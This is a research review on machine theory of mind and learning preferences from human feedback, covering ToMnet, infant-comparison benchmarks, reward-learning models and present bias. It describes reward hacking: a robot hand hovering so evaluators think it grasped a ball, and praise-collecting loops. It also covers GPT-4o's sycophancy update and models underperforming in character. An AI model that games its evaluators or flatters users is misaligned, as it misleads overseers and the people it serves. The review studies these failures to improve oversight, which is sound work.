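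Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that a learner can acquire an implicit grasp of false belief just by watching competent agents who can't see everything. However, the conditions favoured their model, ToMnet, which saw every square and every action and was tested on the same kinds of agents it had trained on. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) lists ToMnet's need for a large amount of training data as a limitation. To make ToMnet report beliefs as well as predict actions, Rabinowitz and colleagues had to train it on the agents' own reports of where they thought the objects were. They doubt that this method would scale to real life, where people reveal much less of what they believe.

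*ToMCAT* (2025) extends this design to teams, so that one model can predict the behaviour of several kinds of teammate from the point of view of several kinds of observer.

### Predicting an agent without knowing what it wants

ToMnet's success is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because a system can predict behaviour without dividing it into preferences and a planner. Rabinowitz and colleagues point out that ToMnet, unlike inverse reinforcement learning, doesn't have to infer a reward function.

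When the researchers limited ToMnet's summary of each agent's character to two numbers and plotted them, agents that preferred the same object appeared close together. The researchers knew which object each agent preferred because they had written the agents' reward functions, which they used to colour the dots. Without the colours, the plot would show only that some agents behave alike. To read a cluster as "agents that want the pink object", you have to assume that agents go towards what they want.

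An agent that hates the pink object but always seeks what it hates would take the same route to it as an agent that loves it. ToMnet would predict both agents equally well and give them the same summary. This would be good enough for a robot that only has to keep out of their way, but a robot meant to bring them what they like would need to tell them apart.

### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

ToMnet's training and test episodes came from the same source, so its success doesn't show how abstract its knowledge was. In *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) raised this objection and designed a harder test that infants could also take. The test uses short, silent cartoons of simple shapes moving around a grid, seen from above. Eight videos establish how an agent behaves. The viewer then sees one ending that fits the agent's goals and another that looks more like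 the earlier videos but doesn't make sense. Infants should look longer at the senseless ending, and a network should make a larger prediction error on it.

The benchmark comes with 28,000 training episodes. In some, an agent goes to a single object, and in others it always picks the same object from the two beside it. In the rest, one agent replaces another, or an agent uses a key to remove a barrier around it. To pass the tests, a network has to combine what it learned from different kinds of episode.

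Gandhi and colleagues tested three networks inspired by ToMnet. Two of them, one simple and one recurrent (processing the video in order), predicted the agent's next movement. The third, also recurrent, predicted the next frame of the video. All three learned the training episodes well, but their accuracy was uneven on the tests, where guessing would score 50%.

| What the network should have learned | Simple network | Recurrent network | Video network |
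|---|---|---|---|
| An agent prefers an object, not a place | 26.3% | 48.3% | 47.6% |
| One agent's preference needn't be another's | 48.7% | 48.2% | 50.3% |
| An agent that has been efficient won't take a needlessly long path | 99.1% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| An agent won't fetch the key if there is no barrier | 98.8% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| An agent fetches the key only if the barrier blocks its way to the object | 47.1% | 56.8% | 62.9% |

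In the test of preference, the two objects change places after the agent has repeatedly gone to one of them. The simple network scored well below 50% because it usually predicted that the agent would return to the same place. The other two networks didn't use the agent's earlier choices, and in about 70% of trials predicted that it would go to the nearer object. Their training included 10,000 episodes in which agents chose consistently between two objects, but those objects were beside the agent, and the networks apparently didn't generalise to objects farther away.

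The high efficiency scores also need careful interpretation, because a network can do well by learning what short paths look like. The two recurrent networks kept predicting short paths for agents that had already wandered for no reason.

Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (*Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, 2023) then showed the videos to 11-month-olds over Zoom. In a first experiment with 26 infants and a second with 58, the infants looked longer when an agent switched to the other object, and when a previously efficient agent took a pointless detour. The result for objects only just reached significance in the second experiment (p = 0.049). That experiment also included the benchmark's other four tasks, and infants showed no reliable surprise in any of them. For example, they gave no sign of expecting a preference to be specific to one agent.

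The networks were a poor match for the infants. A hypothetical network that never registered surprise would have matched them better, with an average error of 0.143, compared with 0.297 for the best of the three. But it would have done well partly because infants reacted so little in four of the six tasks. The safest conclusion is only that infants expected an agent to keep pursuing the same object, while networks trained on thousands of relevant examples did not predict this.

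Stojnić and colleagues also conclude that infants expect efficient behaviour even from an agent that has been inefficient, but the evidence is weak. Infants weren't reliably surprised when an inefficient agent stayed inefficient. The conclusion depends on the study finding no reliable difference between this reaction and their reaction to the efficient agent's detour, and a small study can easily miss a real difference.

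Later models have done better. In *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions*, Hein and Diepold found that a video transformer's responses were closer to infants' than those of the recurrent networks, though analysing its errors made them more cautious. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) instead built in the assumptions that agents have goals, preferences and some degree of efficiency. Its model infers the details for each agent from the eight videos, and reportedly does very well on most of the tasks.

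An explicit prior about agents may succeed where learning from thousands of examples failed. That doesn't make the prior necessary, since a better network or more varied training might produce the same knowledge. Applying such a prior also requires outside information because, as Stojnić and colleagues note, a video doesn't by itself identify which shapes are agents and which are objects.

### Artificial fish

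Unlike the benchmark's networks, which had to predict agents, the learners in *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines* (McGraw, Lee and Wood, 2023) had no social task. The researchers wanted to know whether a preference for company could come from general learning. In an earlier experiment, real zebrafish preferred to swim near others with the colouring they had grown up around, whatever their own colouring was.

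Each artificial fish saw a virtual tank through a camera on its head and could swim forwards or turn. The fish learned by reinforcement, but their only reward came from curiosity. Each fish predicted what it would see next, and the worse its prediction, the larger its reward. Because of the way the system represented what the fish saw, it mainly rewarded surprises that the fish's own movements could affect. The program did not reward a fish for being near another.

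The researchers raised four orange fish in one plain white tank and four blue fish in another. They then switched off learning and put each fish between an orange shoal and a blue shoal. On average, the fish spent 85.9% of their time near the colour they had grown up with. Five of the eight spent over 90%, and the other three between 55% and 63%, although all eight had the same design and differed only in their random starting connections and experiences. When the researchers put all eight in one tank, they separated by colour.

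McGraw and colleagues explain how a taste for surprise could produce a preference for the familiar. They suggest that other fish were the least predictable things in the tank, so a curious young fish learned to approach them and kept the habit once learning stopped. They stress that learning has to stop, because a fish that stayed curious would keep looking for new surprises and probably wouldn't settle on its own group. Real animals also have limited learning periods. Some young birds, for example, become attached to whatever they see in the first days after hatching.

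*Wanting to be Understood* (2025) reports a simulation that supports this warning. Its agents, which also learned from a form of curiosity, could interact with another agent or with other things. They strongly preferred the other agent for a brief period about a tenth of the way through training, but had no such preference by the end. A researcher who stopped training during that period could have concluded that curiosity makes agents sociable.

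The fish show that a learner can come to prefer company without an innate concept of a companion. The researchers don't report testing fish without curiosity or in a more interesting tank, so it isn't clear which parts of the setup are necessary. The plain tank may matter a great deal, since the fish had little to look at except each other. The fish also learned nothing about what other fish want. They resemble Trevarthen's two-month-olds as his critics would describe them, who like company but show no sign of having a theory about it.

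### Agents that learn by following an expert

Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, tested what a learner needs in order to copy someone else. They built a simulated world of hills and obstacles in which a player tries to visit coloured spheres in a secret order, earning 1 point for each correct sphere and losing 1 for each wrong one. With five spheres, a random guess at the order is right one time in twelve. Sometimes the player can follow an expert, a simple bot programmed with the correct order.

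The learner's only reward was its own score. To see how much it learned from the expert, the researchers measured

CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E

where E is the expert's score, and the learner's score is A_full with the expert there throughout, A_half with the expert there for the first half, and A_solo alone. Suppose the expert scores 20. A learner that follows perfectly but forgets at once scores 20, 10 and 0, which gives a CT of 0.75. One that also remembers the route scores 20, 20 and 0, for a CT of 1. A learner that has no need of the expert scores the same in all three cases, so its CT is 0.

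In a small world, the learner first explored without much success, then learned to follow the expert, and then to remember the route after the expert had gone. Finally it learned to find the order by trial and error, and its score rose above the expert's. The researchers made the worlds harder as the learner improved, to stop it from outgrowing the expert.

They then trained versions of the learner with one ingredient missing:

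| Missing ingredient | Result |
|---|---|
| The expert | Scored 0, and learned to avoid the spheres altogether |
| Memory | Scored 0 |
| The training signal for attending to others | Scored 0, and treated the expert as background noise |
| The expert's temporary absences | Followed the expert but didn't remember the route |
| Worlds that get harder as the learner improves | Learned much less in complex worlds |

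The training signal for attending to others bears most directly on innateness. During training, the learner had to predict the other player's position relative to its own, and the program corrected its predictions using the true position. The signal didn't reward following, and the learner no longer needed it after training. Learners trained with the signal developed an internal record of whether the expert was present.

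This learner did need a built-in assumption about others, but only one corresponding to attending to faces and voices, the weakest of the six candidates listed at the start. It learned from its own score that following the expert was worthwhile, although the programmers didn't tell it that the expert had a goal or knew the order. Bhoopchand and colleagues compare the signal to the attention that infants pay to people from a very young age, and they endorse Heyes's view that this kind of learning is a "cognitive gadget".

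The artificial fish came to approach one another without such a signal, perhaps because their tanks were so bare. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest that the need for the signal depends on how much the expert stands out from its surroundings, and that a simpler world or a better learning algorithm might make it unnecessary. A kitchen full of pans and running water is closer to the world Bhoopchand and colleagues used than to a white tank, so a child may benefit from a bias towards people even if it isn't strictly necessary.

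An earlier report on the same project, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), includes a short proof that a learner can't learn anything useful from an expert's behaviour if the learner can see everything that affects its reward, keeps a separate estimate for every possible situation, and gets rewards that don't depend on what the expert does. A learner has a reason to watch others only if they might know something it doesn't, or if it has to generalise between situations.

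The learner also came to assume that experts are right, which nobody intended. When the expert demonstrated a wrong order, the learner followed it and kept repeating it after the expert had left, losing points each time it entered a wrong sphere. Almost every expert in its training had been right, so it had no experience of doubting one. The researchers suggest training it with experts who make mistakes or have different objectives.

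Like the simulated infant that learned to follow its caregiver's gaze, this learner benefits from the expert only because the same things are good for both. It doesn't work out what the expert wants. If the two earned points for different orders, the learner would still follow the expert and lose points, at least until further training taught it not to. The researchers say it is an open question whether such training could lead an agent to represent others' beliefs and desires.

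### Why language models are a different kind of test

Language models contain much more information about people than any of these systems, but they are a poor test of whether a learner can get its assumptions from raw behaviour. ToMnet was trained on records of agents moving around a grid, whereas a language model is trained on sentences such as "Ann went back to the hall because she thought her umbrella was still there", in which the writer has already interpreted Ann's behaviour. The training text may also include psychologists' descriptions of false-belief tests, with the answers. Developers then usually train the model further on people's approval, which adds more human judgement.

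If a language model understands people well, that is good evidence that a learner can acquire assumptions about them from language, but weak evidence about learning from behaviour, because text already interprets what people do. Removing words such as "think" and "want" wouldn't change this. "She searched the hall" still implies that she was after something, and so do "hid", "chased" and "offered". A fair test would train a model on recordings of what people do, without anyone's description of it.

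### False beliefs in language models

Early tests of theory of mind in language models gave mixed results. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* reports that in one early study, versions of GPT-3 answered at most 60% of false-belief questions correctly, while people answered 90–100% correctly. In another, accuracy rose from 10% for early versions of GPT-3 to 35% for later ones and 90% for GPT-4. That study suggested that theory of mind had emerged as a by-product of better language skills.

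In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), Tomer Ullman questioned whether language models had learned to reason about beliefs. In a standard test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside, so she should believe that it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent. GPT-3.5 still answered that she would believe the label, although she could see the popcorn. Small changes to other stories also produced wrong answers, which suggests that the model had learned what such stories usually look like, though it might have had trouble with transparency rather than belief. These models are now several generations old, but the method still matters, because a right answer shows little unless the model also changes its answer when the person's belief would change.

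*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* similarly recommends, for tests in general, that researchers first define the ability they want to measure, then work out how performance should vary when they change the task in a controlled way. Researchers also need to control whom the model is imitating. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* found that models can perform below their ability when they play a less capable character.

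A model may also infer what someone believes but fail to use this when predicting or judging their behaviour. Yuling Gu and colleagues tested this with short everyday stories in *SimpleToM* (2024). In one, a shopper picks up a sealed tin of crisps that has mould inside. Most models correctly answered that she didn't know about the mould, but many then predicted that she would report it rather than pay. They did even worse when asked whether paying was reasonable. Reminding a model of its own answer about what the shopper knew helped a great deal.

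A language model needs to be tested both on explaining a false belief in words and on predicting what the belief leads to. For an adult, one of these tests is usually enough, because someone who can explain a false belief can normally also predict what it leads to.

Matthew Riemer and colleagues extend this criticism in *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (2025). They distinguish predicting a partner's actions from responding sensibly to them. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who notices that her opponent always plays rock should play paper. Many of the openly available models they tested predicted their partners well but adapted to them poorly, even when the partner followed a very simple rule. An assistant needs to do both, and the usual question-and-answer tests measure only prediction.

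### Taking people to be too rational

Unlike these tests, *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really Are* (2024) examines whether models are right about how people turn wants into choices. Ryan Liu, Jiayi Geng and colleagues tested several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, against a large collection of people's choices between gambles.

The standard of rationality was expected value, the sum of each prize multiplied by its probability. Suppose someone can have £45 for certain or toss a coin for £100. The coin toss is worth £50 on average, so a person who maximised expected value would take it, but many people prefer the certain £45. Liu, Geng and their colleagues found that the models' predictions were closer to expected value than to what people had chosen. The models made the same error when asked to choose as a person would.

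They then asked the models to infer what someone wanted from a choice she had made, and the models' answers closely matched those of human participants. The two results are consistent because people also tend to assume that others are rational when interpreting their actions. The models seem to have learned how people explain one another's choices better than they learned how people choose.

The models predicted behaviour badly because their implicit planner was too rational, yet they unexpectedly inferred the same preferences that people would infer. Those preferences may still be wrong. People who overestimate someone's rationality can mistake a lapse for a preference, and a model that has learned to interpret people the same way may do so too. The study tested gambles, not temptation, and newer models may do better. But if a model shares people's mistakes about each other, asking people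 to check its conclusions won't reveal those mistakes.

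## Whether approval and correction can be treated as plain reward

People can correct a learner that has misunderstood them. The robot at the lunch counter could treat the woman's smiles as reward and do whatever produces the most of them. Or it could treat each smile as evidence of what she saw, believed and meant. The first method seems to need no theory of other minds, so if it works well enough, a robot may not need assumptions about people.

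### Training a program with two keys

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built a system called TAMER that learns from approval alone. A person watches a program play a game and presses one key to approve of what it has just done or another to disapprove. The program learns to predict how much approval each action will bring in each situation, then takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't learn from silence, because the trainer may have looked away or may already be satisfied.

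Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris, and by the third game it was clearing about 66 lines a game. The other methods in Knox and Stone's main comparison cleared five or fewer at that stage, though two of them reached hundreds of thousands after 3,000 games or more. At least a quarter of the trainers couldn't program.

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards an action will lead to later, but TAMER considers only the approval for the action itself because, Knox and Stone argue, a good trainer has already thought about the consequences. If she approves of a move that scores nothing now but leaves room for the next block, the program needn't work out why. So TAMER does assume that people's approval is a verdict on what the program has just done, including its long-term effects. In a faster game, Knox and Stone also had to make an assumption about how long trainers take to react,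 so they spread the credit for each key press over what the program had done between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier.

### A loop that earns praise

A program that adds up future praise can go wrong where TAMER would not. Suppose a robot has to carry a salad to a table three steps away. Its trainer gives it 1 point of praise for each step towards the table and takes away half a point for each step back, and the task ends when it arrives. Going straight there gains 3 points. But the robot can also stop one step short with 2 points, then repeatedly step back and forward again. Each round loses half a point and gains 1, so after three rounds the robot has 3.5 points, and it can keep adding to its total indefinitely without delivering the salad.

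Researchers call this a positive reward cycle. Whether the robot falls into it depends on how heavily it discounts later praise. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, turning back just before the table and looping forever is worth

(−0.5 + 0.9) / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 2.1

while arriving is worth 1. If γ is below about 0.82, arriving is worth more. TAMER in effect sets γ to 0, so it would walk straight to the table. The woman could also prevent the loop herself, by taking away a full point for each step back or by praising only the robot's arrival.

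In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested whether people avoid such loops. They asked participants to train virtual dogs to reach a house by a path without treading on the garden. Each dog took one step, and the participant responded with anything from a mild shock to a few treats. Of the 39 participants they analysed, 36 gave feedback containing at least one loop that a praise-maximising dog could exploit. Some loops ran through the garden and so included scoldings, but the researchers counted these only if the participant had separately judged that a dog would think the praise worth the scolding.

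In a later experiment, 180 people each trained one of six learning programs, shown on screen as a dog, over ten short "days". Four of the programs maximised praise, and two treated it as information about which steps were right. People taught all six to stay on the path, but could reliably teach only the second kind to go into the house. They didn't cut back their praise when a dog walked back and forth to collect more of it, and the programs that were better at maximising praise tended to learn the task less well. The same pattern appeared when the learner on the screen was a four-year-old boy. Simulated teachers succeeded with every program by giving a large reward for entering the house and punishing wrong steps, so the praise-maximising programs were able to learn the task.

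### Reading praise as a message

The message-reading programs avoid the loop because praise stops being useful to them once it has shown what the teacher wants. Each program starts with a range of behaviours that the teacher might want and uses her feedback to infer which one it is. Suppose a program assumes that she praises a right step 90% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time, and it starts with a 50% probability that a step forward is right. That probability rises to 90% after one smile and nearly 99% after two. A third smile would add almost nothing, so the program has no reason to go back for one.

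This program needs more assumptions about people than TAMER does. It assumes that the teacher has a target in mind and is trying to convey it, much as infants assume according to the theory of natural pedagogy. It also assumes that praise means "right". Ho and colleagues point out that the reverse code, in which a treat means "wrong", is possible in principle but hard to take seriously, and they suggest that praise can mean "right" because it is pleasant. If they are correct, a child's liking for smiles could determine whether the child reads them as "right" or "wrong", and the behaviourist's innate rewards would help make communication possible.

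What praise communicates can depend on what the teacher knows. Ho and colleagues describe earlier studies in which learners took praise as a good sign if the teacher didn't know their ability, and as a bad sign if the teacher did. If a teacher who knows a pupil well congratulates her on an easy sum, she may conclude that he expects little of her. Punishment also seems to work partly by communicating a message. In *Punishment*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues report that people expect a punishment that gets a message across but leaves the offender no worse off to be as effective as one that leaves the offender worse off.

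These experiments studied how people teach, so they don't show how real children and dogs learn. Ho and colleagues think both can probably read feedback as a message, since people manage to train them. But a dog that treated feedback as plain reward would also end up in the house if it tired of walking back and forth, or thought only about the next biscuit. The two kinds of learner can't be told apart when the task is a single action, such as pressing a lever once.

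Ho and colleagues note that short-sightedness also has a drawback, because it stops a program from generalising usefully to later actions. A robot that has learned only which steps the woman approves of will need her help again when someone moves the table.

### Evaluators who are mistaken about what happened

Unlike the dog trainers, people who judge AI systems often can't see exactly what the system did. In one early experiment, people judged videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it appeared to have grasped it. A program that maximises approval will learn to put the hand there. Asking what the evaluators meant helps only up to a point, because they said clearly that they wanted the ball grasped but were wrong about whether it had been.

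Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose that the learner should credit the approval to what the evaluator believed she saw. They describe behaviour by its features, such as "the hand grasps the ball". For each feature i, let λᵢ be how far it is really present, εᵢ how far the evaluator believes it is present, and Rᵢ how much she likes it. Then

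value to her = sum of λᵢRᵢ
feedback she gives = sum of εᵢRᵢ

In the robot's case, suppose grasping is the only feature that matters and is worth 1 to her. The hand is only in front of the ball, so λ is 0, but she believes it has grasped the ball, so ε is 1. She therefore gives feedback of 1 for behaviour worth 0. A learner that treats this feedback as plain reward assigns hovering a value of 1, whereas one that has information about her belief can infer that she values grasping at 1 and start attempting to grasp.

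Some ambiguity may remain even if the learner knows the evaluator's beliefs exactly. Suppose that in every video where she believes the hand grasped the ball, she also believes it lifted the ball. The learner can then infer only the total value of grasping and lifting from her feedback. If the hand can grasp without lifting, the learner doesn't know what that is worth to her. One video in which she believes the hand grasped the ball and left it on the table would be enough to separate the two values. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if the combinations of features the evaluator believes she has seen are varied enough to account for every combination that can really occur.

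The difficulty is knowing what the evaluator believed. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can model her beliefs precisely, or even list the features she thinks in. They show that a looser model is enough if it can represent any values and feedback the true model allows, and if it has no remaining ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, which they hope can be translated into human concepts. They have not yet tested this theoretical proposal. The need for such a method is growing, and they also cite experiments in which language models misled people who lacked the time or skill to check the models' answers.

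### Beliefs about what the learner can do

An evaluator who sees everything correctly may still give misleading feedback if she is wrong about what the learner will do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road inland. Suppose arriving by the cliff road is worth 1, arriving by the inland road 0.5, and going over the cliff −10. If a labeller (a person paid to compare examples) thinks the car will crash on the cliff road 1% of the time, she values that road at 0.89 and prefers it. If the car will really crash 10% of the time, the cliff road is worth −0.1, and her feedback has trained the car to take the worse road.

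Dandekar and colleagues keep the noisily rational rule but change its inputs. In their model, the labeller compares how much better each action is than the car's usual behaviour, assuming that the car will go on to drive as she imagines. They say she should imagine the best driving that this training could produce, which may be well short of perfect.

They also prove a limit on the harm from a wrong belief. Let δ be the labeller's error about the value of one action, compared with the ideal belief. Then

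result of training ≥ best possible result − δ / (1 − γ)

If δ is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, the loss is at most 5. If γ is 0.99, the loss can reach 50, so the guarantee is weak for tasks in which the distant future matters. The proof also assumes that the labeller makes no random mistakes, that she compares single steps, and that the program follows all her comparisons.

In one simulation, a program had to cross a grid with cliffs along one side, and it moved at random some fixed fraction of the time. Simulated labellers compared its routes, each assuming some level of randomness. When half the program's moves were random, labellers who knew this produced an average score of −7.36, and labellers who thought it never moved at random produced −8.45. Accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four levels of randomness tested. At the fourth, where 10% of moves were random, labellers who assumed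 perfect control did better than those who knew the truth (3.11 against 1.47).

Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether real people's comparisons depend on such beliefs. One group first watched a simulated car drive well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos of legal driving, each showing a faster car and a more cautious one. Each group had 46 people after the researchers excluded those who failed attention checks and evened up the groups. Those who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed reliably from the third.

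Seeing a crash might also make people value caution more, whatever they think of this car. The experiment can't easily separate that from a change in belief. Either way, people's comparisons depended partly on something outside the pair of videos. A learner that treated the comparisons as plain reward would attribute the difference to the driving.

### Attention and habit

People also give poor feedback when they don't look closely. A rater may pick a fluent answer over a correct one because the mistake is hard to find. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, represents this with a small change to the usual rule:

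log-odds of choosing A over B = default + attention × value difference

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing A to the probability of choosing B. The value difference is how much better A is than B by the rater's own standards after careful thought. Attention, which is zero or more, measures how much that difference affects her choice. The default is any tendency to choose A for reasons unrelated to its value, such as its position on the screen or a familiar format.

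Suppose raters choose answer A 7 times in 10. The log-odds are 0.85, as they were for the woman's seven salads. All of these explanations fit:

| What may be going on | Attention | Default pull towards A | A's real lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters read carefully, and A is somewhat better | 1 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Raters skim, and A is far better | 0.1 | 0 | 8.5 |
| The answers are equally good, but A looks more polished | 1 | 0.85 | 0 |
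| B is better, but A looks much more polished | 1 | 1.85 | −1 |

Attention can't be negative in this model, so nobody deliberately chooses against her own values. That rules out the explanation Armstrong and Mindermann described, in which her preferences are reversed, but reversed values can still fit her choices once the default is included. Xing proves that for any set of values, some set of defaults fits the choices perfectly, so a larger reward model or more comparisons of the same kind won't help identify her values.

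Even without defaults, uneven attention can put the answers in the wrong order. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. Raters choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time, because C's fault is easy to see beside B and hard to see beside A. The majority is right about every pair, but the standard method gives each answer a single score, and B's big win over C raises its score above A's. If raters paid the same attention to every pair, the method would get the order right and misjudge only the size of the gaps.

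Inattention also makes data less useful. In the simplest case, with no default, the number of comparisons needed to tell which answer is better grows with the inverse square of attention, so a tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times as many comparisons.

Xing looked for signs of this in about 15,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. No single set of scores for the models could reproduce the votes (p = 0.008), as we would expect if attention were uneven. But the mismatch was small, and combining votes from many people on many questions could cause it even if voters paid full attention.

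A second dataset suggests that response times could help to show whether a rater found two answers equally good or just didn't notice the difference. In 31,854 trials, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. But judging angles is much simpler than judging answers, and a rater who misses a mistake may decide quickly.

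### Flattery in GPT-4o

An update to GPT-4o, one of the models in OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a well-documented case of approval failing as a reward at scale. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably increased the flattery. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including this one, may have contributed, though each had looked beneficial by itself.

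OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. A trial that measures user approval is poorly suited to detecting flattery, which can itself win approval.

None of the remedies described so far obviously fits this case. Unlike the robot hand's evaluators, who misjudged what the hand had done, users could see the answers in full, so they needn't have been mistaken about what the model did. Most of them also weren't trying to teach the model anything, so a learner that treated each click as a lesson would have misinterpreted them. A user who clicks thumbs-up under a flattering answer may be accurately reporting that she enjoyed it. The developers still have to decide how her enjoyment relates to what she would favour on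 reflection.

OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of, but it would help less when a user is happy to hear for years that all her ideas are good.

### The case for plain reward

Despite these failures, developers have good reasons to keep using approval as reward. Approval is easy to collect, since a click takes a second and millions of people can provide one, whereas Lang and Forré's method requires knowing what each evaluator believed. It also works much of the time. TAMER's trainers taught it Tetris in a few games, and Christiano and colleagues' raters taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, both without a model of what the human thought the program was doing. Even after withdrawing the update, OpenAI described the thumbs data as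 often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

An explicit model of people can also seem reasonable but be wrong, and this can make a program harder to train. One of the message-reading programs in the dog experiments began by treating 2,592 possible behaviours as equally likely to be what the teacher wanted. The other considered only the 398 that would make sense if she thought of each square as good, bad or neutral. People had more trouble training the second program. When they praised it for walking along the path, it at first interpreted the praise to mean that the path was a good place to be.

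A mistaken model of the evaluator's beliefs could do worse than treating approval as plain reward. Suppose the evaluator saw that the robot hand was only in front of the ball, and approved because it was getting closer. A learner that assumes she was fooled will attribute her approval to a grasp, although neither she nor the learner believes one took place. The learner can misinterpret disapproval in the same way. If the woman frowns at her salad, it may infer that she has misread the label and keep bringing salad, whereas a robot trained only to reduce frowns will at least try something else.

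Developers can sometimes improve the feedback instead of changing the learner. They could show evaluators the robot hand from a second angle, or ask teachers to praise only finished tasks. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labellers about a system's known limitations and showing them how it currently behaves. All of these can work with a learner that just maximises approval. But the developers are then supplying knowledge of people that the learner lacks, for example that evaluators watching a video can think a hand is holding a ball when it isn't, or that people praise effort before a task is finished.

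## Whether a model of the person should be assumed, learned or avoided

A designer who wants a machine to serve people can write down a theory of how people choose, let the machine learn one from data, or give it an aim that seems to need no such theory. Each option relies on different assumptions about people and fails in different ways.

### Writing down the biases

Noisy rationality is the usual choice because it is simple and often good enough, but it treats every lapse as random. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) instead builds particular lapses into the model of how a person plans. One is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. If k is 1 and each step is a day, $110 tomorrow counts as $55, so $100 now seems better. But $110 in 31 days counts as $3.44 and $100 in 30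 days as $3.23, so the larger sum seems better. A person who discounts like this plans to wait for the $110 but takes the $100 once it is available.

Only some people foresee that they will give in to temptation. In one example, Alice takes the shortest road to a vegetarian café but goes into a donut shop on the way. Beth has similar tastes but expects that she would give in too, so she takes a longer road that avoids the shop. The program uses routes like these to infer what someone likes, how steeply she discounts future rewards, whether she foresees giving in, and which places she believes are open.

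The program then received data on someone who ate donuts on two trips and took the longer road to the café on another. It gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that she preferred donuts and treated the café trip as noise.

Evans and colleagues compared the program's conclusions with people's. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought she preferred the café, give or take seven percentage points, so opinion may have been evenly split. People also tend to overestimate one another's rationality, so a program could agree with them and still be wrong. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority.

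### A procrastinator misread

Suppose a woman has to file a form that takes 10 units of effort. She pays a charge worth 1 unit for each day she delays, and the final deadline is in 20 days. She counts anything that happens after today at 80% of its value, which economists call present bias. Filing today counts as 10 units, while filing tomorrow seems to count as only 0.8 × (10 + 1) = 8.8. She plans to file tomorrow, but the next day the calculation comes out the same. She files on the last day, for a total of 30 units (10 of effort and 20 in charges), when filing on the first day would have taken only 10.

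A noisily rational learner that compares filing today with filing tomorrow cannot represent this. If waiting leaves her worse off by 1, the rule with β = 1 gives her a 27% chance of waiting each day. If she likes delay enough that waiting leaves her better off by 1, the chance is 73%. After twenty days of waiting, the evidence favours a liking for delay by e²⁰, or about 500 million to one, and an assistant that relied on it would prevent anyone from reminding her about the form.

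*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) describes a similar danger for people whose decisions combine a fast, automatic system with a slow, deliberate one. A learner that assumes these people are rational can infer the wrong goals and recommend changes that make them worse off.

Building in present bias creates the opposite risk, because people also delay for good reasons, such as waiting for a quiet afternoon to fill in the form. In *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, Heidhues and Strack (2021) consider an economist who sees only when people complete a task. They assume that the payoff from completing it varies randomly from day to day, and that people become no less likely to complete it as the deadline approaches. They prove that any degree of present bias can then explain the data, given a suitable distribution of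 payoffs. The proof covers people who fully foresee their own bias and people who don't foresee it at all.

In one example, two people have thirty days to pay a parking fine. One has no present bias, and the other gives the future 80% of the weight of the present. Their costs of paying vary in slightly different ways, so their chances of paying on any given day differ by less than half a percentage point.

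Economists often deal with this by assuming a convenient shape for the distribution. Heidhues and Strack tested this on a hypothetical person with no present bias, giving the analyst the distribution's true mean and standard deviation but not its shape. An analyst who assumed a normal distribution estimated that the person counted the future at 82% of its value. One who assumed an extreme-value distribution, the family that produces the noisily rational rule, estimated 56%. The assumed shape could therefore make a patient person look like a serious procrastinator.

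Asking her what she would pay to be rid of the task provides more information. In the same example, the analyst still could not learn anything useful about her present bias from five days of such answers. With twenty days, the analyst could estimate it closely, but only if they already knew how she discounts the future in general.

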